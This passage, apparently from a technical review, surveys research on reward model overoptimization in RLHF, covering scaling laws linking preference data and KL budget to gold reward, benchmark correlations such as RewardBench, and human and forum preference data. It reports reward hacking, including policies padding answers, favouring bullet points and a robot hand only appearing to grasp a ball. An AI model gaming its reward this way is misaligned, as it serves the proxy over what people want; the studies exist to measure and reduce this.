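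The threshold may not apply elsewhere. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass it, which Gao and colleagues say contradicts other findings inside OpenAI. They also couldn't find a clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

### A law for data and reward gain

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a formula from a very simple model of RLHF. The formula gives the height of the peak, but not a and b.

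Their model has a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s. For a given prompt, each response is admissible (a candidate answer) with probability p. Before any prompt arrives, an annotator compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. The starting policy picks admissible responses without regard to reward. The trained policy can use the M labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy must be at most K.

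Aouad and colleagues proved that, however the policy uses the labels,

gain in gold reward ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is therefore limited by K or by the amount of data, whichever sets the lower limit. The proof treats the two limits separately.

KL divergence limits the gain because excellent responses are rare. In a normal distribution, responses at least z standard deviations above the mean have a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2). A policy that writes only those responses has a KL divergence of about z²/2, so a divergence of K allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The proof makes this exact with a standard inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + t × s²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/s gives the tightest bound, s × √(2K).

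The data limit follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are admissible for a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about responses that were not compared. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best admissible one. The best of k draws from a normal distribution averages at most √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the bound. This average grows slowly, from about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

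Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to the bound. Their construction takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair once. With M = 10,000, that means 141 responses and 9,870 comparisons, which reveal the complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the admissible ranked responses at random and picks the highest, much as in best-of-N. Its gain is at least a constant times

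s × √(min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so when K and M are both large, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

Noisy labels don't change the form of the law. If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one won. With 141 responses, each has 140 comparisons, so much of the noise averages out. As M grows, the expected loss from picking the wrong response shrinks to zero.

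The assumption of independent rewards is a serious weakness. Reward models are useful because they generalize: a label on one response also helps score similar ones. If a few features determined the gold reward, a modest number of comparisons could be enough to learn it, and the data limit would not apply. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well preference data generalizes across prompts, but they cannot measure it.

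Overoptimization in the strict sense also cannot occur in the theory. The proof assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the labels, so a larger K never lowers the expected gold reward. The law can therefore describe the height of the peak in gold reward, but not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed after it.

### Testing the law

To test their law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

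They optimized with best-of-N and with a method they call tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by exp(r/β), as the ideal policy under a KL penalty would. For each setting, they fit four formulas of the form "constant + constant × f(M)" to the peak gold reward at ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The table gives R², the share of variation each formula explains, for seven of their ten settings.

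| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
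| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the three other settings, all with exact labels and the larger proxies, √(log M) also fit best, with an R² between 0.972 and 0.989. Sampling each choice from the Bradley-Terry model produced the noisy labels and reversed 33.6% of them. The fits were somewhat worse with noisy labels, but the pattern was the same.

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies but found no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better.

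The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range because they are nearly proportional, but they diverge beyond it. Going from 300,000 comparisons, the largest dataset here, to 30 million would add 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under √(log M), and 74% under log M.

The experiment also confounds the amount of data with the variety of prompts and the number of training updates. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement presumably came from the variety of prompts, and a dataset with one comparison per prompt might follow a different curve. The proxies trained in batches of 600 comparisons with a single pass over the data, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes made no difference at 2,000 comparisons,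 but a reward model may well be undertrained after only one update.

Nor were the gold rewards normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores for four prompts, and all four were skewed toward low scores. This affects the KL limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the ideal policy under a KL penalty gains exactly

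β × (KL(policy ‖ starting policy) + KL(starting policy ‖ policy))

in the reward that it trains on. If the scores are normally distributed, both divergences equal s²/(2β²), and the gain works out to s × √(2 × KL). For other distributions the square root is at best an upper bound, so a close fit to the law can't be taken as confirmation of the model behind it.

Training a policy may also yield less reward from the same data than best-of-N or tilting, which leave the policy's weights unchanged. In two tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the largest possible gain at each KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) fell well short. Best-of-N and tilting are therefore favorable tests. Aouad and colleagues propose testing policy training and human preferences next. Experiments with real human labels provide separate evidence on how reward models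 scale with data.

### What ten times the data buys

If the data are the limit and p is 1, the gain is roughly proportional to √(log M). Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 then multiplies it by

√(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(11.51 / 9.21) = 1.12

Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises gold reward by about 12%, and a further increase to a million raises it by less than 10%. Doubling the gold reward reached with 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons, because the logarithm of the number of comparisons would have to quadruple.

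The increase is larger if p is smaller, because fewer comparisons are then relevant to each prompt. With p = 1%, a dataset of 10,000 has the effect of 100 relevant comparisons, and ten times as much data gives a 22% increase. The 12% is thus close to the smallest increase possible under the law while the amount of data is still the limiting factor.

Based on this law, Aouad and colleagues recommend optimizing until K is about log(pM). A policy with K well below that leaves possible gains unused, while one with K well above it risks overoptimizing. Ten times as much data raises the recommended K by only 2.3 nats. In best-of-N, KL grows with log N, so an increase of 2.3 nats takes ten times as many samples.

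Without knowing p, however, a developer can't calculate K from this rule. The experiments suggest that p is small. At 8,192 samples, best-of-N has a KL divergence of about 8 nats. If p were 1, this KL would have become the limiting factor at a few thousand comparisons, and more data would have stopped helping. Instead, the gold reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which would put p below about 1% if the law held exactly. The rule is more useful for adjusting a KL budget that already works than for choosing a new one. Even then, it would need separate calibration for PPO, which uses much more KL for the same amount of optimization.

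### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

In these experiments, the comparisons all came from the starting policy or a fixed reference policy. Developers can also collect new comparisons from the trained policy and start again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh reward model each time and unchanged coefficients, the total gain is

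k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d(a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The last term is the benefit of using k rounds. A second round adds 0.69 × b × d, but a fourth adds only 0.29 × b × d.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a simulated annotator and 1,000 new comparisons per round. In the first round, the gold reward eventually collapsed below zero at high KL. By the fourth, it stayed positive, although some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The experiment does not directly test the formula, because their best method restarted the policy from the supervised model each round.

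Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Training on only the latest 1,000 also gave much better results than the first round, even though the training set was no larger. Fresh comparisons evidently helped by covering responses that the trained policy was likely to write, as the coverage bounds would predict.

Another remedy that needs no new data is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and penalize responses that they score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated annotator and a quarter of the labels reversed, and found that it prevented overoptimization in best-of-N and raised the final gold reward by up to about 75%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles trained on human labels reduced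 reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors, such as overrating answers written as lists.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

A simulated annotator's labels are correct by definition. Human labels can differ from what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues describe this gap as the main limitation of their work. Labelers may choose a response that only appears to be what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, for example, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected this mistake.

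Random inconsistency is easier to simulate. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their labels, regardless of how far apart the two responses scored, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad and colleagues' noise falls mostly on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label matters less. The errors are independent in both cases, but human labelers often share biases, such as favoring long or confident answers. Researchers could simulate a length bias by adding a bonus for length to the annotator's scores and measuring the gold reward without it, but none of these experiments did so.

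The gold model and the proxies may also share errors, which would hide some of the reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and built reward models from each. When one reward model picked the best of N responses, those built from the same copy gave its choices higher scores than those built from other copies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and all the proxies belonged to the GPT-3 family, so their curves may understate overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using two different families.

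Finally, the gold model may become unreliable as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes to judge stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those were all human stories, and the policies' stories soon looked different. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line.

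Raychev and colleagues used this gold model to compare reward models that reason before judging with ones that answer immediately. The gold model usually scored policies higher when they were trained with the immediate-answer reward models. But when another language model compared stories from two pairs of these policies, it chose the story from the immediate-answer policy in only 42 of 80 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

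## Comparisons of reward model scores with the policies they train

Researchers can measure the gold reward when the annotator is simulated, but they have to choose what the annotator rewards. In another design, they score many ordinary reward models on a benchmark, train a copy of the same policy with each, and test the resulting policies with exams, chat prompts or human votes. If the benchmark is informative, reward models with higher scores should produce better policies.

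Studies usually summarize the relationship between reward model scores and policy quality with the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in policy quality that a linear fit to the scores explains, so r = 0.4 leaves 84% unexplained. Each reward model gives one data point and requires a full training run, so most of these studies have fewer than 20 points.

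Most of these comparisons use RewardBench, a benchmark from 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 2,985 prompts about chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. Its score is essentially ranking accuracy. More specialized benchmarks followed, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists some for long documents, mathematics, images and the preferences of individual users.

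### Accuracy and policy quality

An early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The team used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the result held for all three. To vary accuracy, the team took reward models from different points in their training. For relevance, accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

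This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. The trained policies were judged by reward models with accuracies of 70 to 78%, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. The comparison also selects the best run from several moderately accurate reward models and only one most accurate model, so the best run would probably come from a moderately accurate one even if they were all equally good. Differences in reward variance might explain part of the result, but not consistently. The winning reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality.

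Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, isolated accuracy better. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which makes 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

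(gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold reward itself − gold reward at the start)

Accuracy on RewardBench prompts correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Always choosing the most accurate of the nine proxies would have beaten random choice, but would often have missed the best one. The resulting policies had an average 1/rank of 0.63 with best-of-N and 0.52 with PPO, where 1 means always first and random choice gives 0.31.

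Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy's errors were pure noise, with both the noise and the gold reward normally distributed. They solved the resulting equations numerically, but the solution has a simple form:

share of the proxy gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

If a reward model's errors were just noise, its accuracy alone would determine how well it works. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of each gain in proxy reward would also be a gain in gold reward, rising to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. The ten reward models did not follow this curve closely. Some combinations with similar accuracy showed almost no overoptimization, while in others the gold reward clearly fell as optimization continued. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damaging errors were not just noise.

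Drawing the accuracy test's responses from the policy's own starting model raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy toward high-scoring responses, which the reward model therefore needs to judge accurately.

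### Human votes and larger reward models

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies, which none of those experiments did. They tested nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used its highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen response and one of the 16, picked by random rank, as the rejected one. They trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO and entered all nine copies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

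| Model | Arena score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Trained with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| Trained with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
| Trained with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
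| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

The choice of reward model mattered. The best one gave the Llama model a 38-point lead over its original version, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement. Among these nine strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores for the trained policies.

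Frick and colleagues built a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Their evaluations correlated at 0.77 with the Arena results. Plain ranking accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of those results, while a reward model's ability to put 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no predictive value. Scoring a reward model by its weakest category worked better than using its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

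PPE had an advantage, however, because its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts all came from Chatbot Arena. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy on a benchmark can predict results when the benchmark resembles how the reward model is used, but it is weaker evidence that PPE is the better benchmark elsewhere.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the benefits of making the reward model larger and of giving it more data. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other preference datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, by PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The last column shows the policy's average score on 11 benchmarks, which was 56.8 before PPO.

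| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-N | School math after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-N on UltraFeedback but added only 0.6 points after PPO. Its one large benefit was a five-point gain in school math, which almost vanished with the mixture. The extra data raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by 19 points, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

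The kind of preference data made a much larger difference. When Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on five datasets, each capped at about 61,000 pairs, the policies' average scores ranged from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena votes to 62.2 with UltraFeedback. The Arena policy's average was lower than before training, mainly because its safety score fell sharply. Each policy trained on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

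### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes a more thorough comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, which keeps it separate from the benchmarks later used to evaluate the policies. In five areas (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A sixth area tests questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Reward models score roughly 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

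The benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well. A fine-tuned model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of test questions, and each of 113 reward models was used to select the highest-scoring response. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that a reward model could add little, which weakened the signal.

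They then trained the same model by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, and DPO had raised that average to 60.3 using the preference data that many of the reward models were trained on.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
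| The same, but with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine sound reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policies after PPO. The second-lowest scorer produced the best policy. Very bad reward models did have a visible effect, and the worst of them ruined the policy.

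The Llama-based reward models gave the most puzzling results. They had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among the policy's responses, yet training with one of them barely improved the policy. This is harder to explain because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same base model.

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the starting policy, so it mostly tests responses that policy would write anyway. These reward models may score such responses accurately but fail on the ones that PPO moves toward. Another possible explanation is the scale of their scores, because the same KL penalty restrains a policy less when the differences in reward are larger. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a penalty about a third smaller and the gap remained, but that rules out only a small part of the possible range of scales.

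The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends almost entirely on the choice of reward models. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.72 for all 17 models, −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels, and −0.26 for the nine sound models alone. With only nine points, −0.26 is indistinguishable from zero.

A different benchmark would not have helped, because scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE all had correlations of at least 0.89 with one another over the 17 reward models. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so overoptimization later in training doesn't count against the reward model. This may make sound reward models look more alike than they are.

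### Answer length and the reasons behind a verdict

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, suggests that reward hacking might separate good reward models from each other if accuracy doesn't. The researchers trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench scores rose only from 92.0 to 95.2 with size. They then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

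The policies differed more than those scores suggest. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge grades answers to difficult user requests, the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best result after adjustment for length and formatting. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. On programming tests, results with the different reward models were within 1% of each other.

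Some of this advantage may come from the training recipe, which was the same for all the reward models, had no KL penalty and suited the largest. In other runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training collapsed early until the researchers changed how they averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards. These changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. The largest reward model, tested on a different policy, did equally well without these changes. Small reward models may therefore do worse partly because their training settings need more careful tuning.

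*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) looked at whether the written reasons of generative reward models, which scalar reward models don't produce, could explain why similarly accurate reward models train policies that perform differently. It compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within one point of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

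The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B often reached correct verdicts for unsound reasons. In an example from Lai and colleagues' paper, someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A generative reward model picks that reply because it uses bullet points, so a policy trained with that reward model would learn to write bullet points. To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and compare the reward model's explanation with it. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%.

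They then compared how well two scores predict policy quality. One is ordinary accuracy, and the other counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons are also right. The paper doesn't state the number of reward models, but there appear to be seven, and RRM-32B is an outlier. The last two columns exclude it and use the published results for the other six.

| Benchmark | Verdicts | Verdicts and reasons | Verdicts, without RRM-32B | Verdicts and reasons, without RRM-32B |
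|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Checking the reasons predicts the outcome better than ordinary accuracy does in every case, but the large gap between them depends on a single reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, ordinary accuracy also predicts the outcome fairly well. The RRM-32B result may still be the most useful part of the finding, because developers want to detect such failures in advance.

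### Why the correlations disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in optimization method. Wen et al. and Malik et al. both found that reward model accuracy predicts results better under best-of-N than under PPO. This makes sense because reward variance affects PPO but not best-of-N, and PPO shifts the policy toward responses that no benchmark contains. Frick et al. used DPO, which is closer to best-of-N because the reward model ranks responses from the starting policy once and doesn't score what the policy writes later. Their correlation of 0.77 is compatible with much lower correlations for PPO.

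How closely a benchmark matches the policy's intended use also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with GRPO. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. In both papers, the benchmark with the better correlation was designed by the same people who reported it.

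The importance of matching the reward model's base to the policy's is harder to assess. A match was decisive in Malik and colleagues' experiment, but Wang, Lee and colleagues used reward models from the Qwen2.5 family to train policies that started from Qwen3, with large gains on Arena-Hard. In the Arena experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward came third even though its base differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. That is sensible, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that reward models from other families fail.

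Studies also differ in the range of reward model quality they cover. Accuracy looked like a useful guide to policy quality when Wen and colleagues deliberately included poor reward models, but RewardBench scores looked misleading when Frick and colleagues chose only strong ones. Both results can hold if a reward model must be reasonably accurate but other properties matter more beyond that point. Wang, Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern from practice. Reward models with low RewardBench scores typically produced poor policies, but the top scorer didn't necessarily produce the best one.

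Finally, the samples are small. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for Frick and colleagues having tried a dozen metrics in a dozen domains. But small samples can't explain everything, because accuracy still predicted the results poorly when Shang and colleagues averaged three training runs for each combination of policy and reward model.

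### Correlation and cause

Even a strong, precise correlation would not show that making a particular reward model more accurate improves the policy, because reward models differ in many ways at once. A 72-billion-parameter reward model is more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter one, but it is also less easily swayed by style and gives steadier scores, and any of these differences could be the reason the policy improves. Confounding can also hide a benefit of accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based reward models were the most accurate but fit the policy poorly, which made accuracy look harmful.

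A shared bias can also produce a correlation between reward model scores and policy scores. If the benchmark labels and the judge of the final policies both favor long answers, a reward model that favors them will score well and so will its policy, even if the answers are no more useful.

A few of these studies include a more informative experiment that changes only one thing at a time. Lai and colleagues trained two reward models from the same Qwen3 model on the same data, rewarding the first for any correct verdict and the second only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. With 8 billion parameters, the reward models' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, yet the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7, respectively. With 14 billion, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Better reasons therefore seem to improve the policy independently of accuracy,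 at least when a strong model like Gemini 3 Pro can supply the reference explanations.

Malik and colleagues' results come closest to such a test for extra preference data. They had one dataset of 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o and another of 80,000 comparisons collected from existing datasets. For every base model they tried, training on both gave a higher benchmark score than training on either alone. Three of their PPO runs used reward models with the same base model, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The two reward models trained only on the larger dataset scored 58.9 and 60.0 on RewardBench 2, and the one trained on both scored 68.0.

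After PPO, the policies trained with the first two reward models, which had the same data and settings, averaged 60.3 and 59.5. The policy trained with the third, which had 80,000 more comparisons, averaged 60.4. The added comparisons thus improved the policy by 0.1 to 0.9 points, while the first two policies differed from each other by 0.8 points.

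## Experiments that add and clean human preference labels

In Malik and colleagues' experiment, 80,000 extra comparisons clearly improved the reward model but hardly improved the policy. Other researchers have varied the number of human labels much more widely, from a few thousand to 15 million, and some have instead changed how carefully people made the labels. In most of these experiments, researchers evaluated only the reward model, but in a few they also trained a policy.

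### The first curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, then trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the model's size raised ranking accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1 points, so eight times as much data added about 3.3. That rate can't continue for long, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already close to the accuracy of a single human.

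The labels took thousands of hours of work, partly because labelers in a previous OpenAI project had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work, until labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

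*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected far more data for its chat model: 1.4 million comparisons, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. As the data accumulated, Meta retrained its reward models, used them to improve the chat model, and collected the next comparisons on the improved model's responses. Reward model accuracy was still rising when collection ended.

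However, Meta's curve doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. The test pairs came from all the batches, and later batches contained responses from newer policies, so a reward model trained on more batches had also seen responses more like those in the test. Some of the improvement probably came from newer data, as in the iterated experiments with a simulated annotator.

The comparisons also became harder to judge as the policy improved, because annotators more often saw two good responses. The share of near-ties rose sharply. Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs when they had rated one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure.

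### Fifteen million forum votes

Forum users vote on answers for free, while few developers can afford to pay for tens of millions of comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes is labeled as better. The team trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on three kinds of existing tests.

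On adversarial tests, where the worse response reads well but contains an inserted error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily for models of all sizes. On objective tests, which pair right and wrong answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the benefit depended on model size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest model improved on none.

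Subjective tests, in which the reward model predicts the choices of Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4, showed no such benefit. The loss soon leveled off or rose.

Answer length explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model was right about 82% of forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The second figure then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the first stayed about the same. Training on millions of pairs thus weakened the reward model's reliance on length. Many Chatbot Arena voters and AI judges favor long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stops relying on length can become less accurate at predicting their choices. But when Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, more data still brought no improvement on the subjective tests, possibly because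 forum voters and chatbot users want different things.

The forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training, before other preference data. The table shows the accuracy, corrected for style, of 72-billion-parameter reward models on Chatbot Arena votes and on mathematics.

| Later training data | Arena votes, without forum data | Arena votes, with forum data | Math, without forum data | Math, with forum data |
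|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

The benefit was smallest with the largest dataset. On Arena votes, training only on 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a mixture of existing preference datasets, worked better than training on 15 million forum votes and then on HelpSteer2. Forum votes can partly substitute for more relevant comparisons, but they do this poorly where taste matters.

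Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, starting one of them from the forum-trained model. They then used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO. The forum data raised the policy's scores on five in-house tests by 1.1 to 7.9 points, or 4.2 on average. Code improved most, but creative writing also gained 4.6 points, which was unexpected given the results on the subjective tests.

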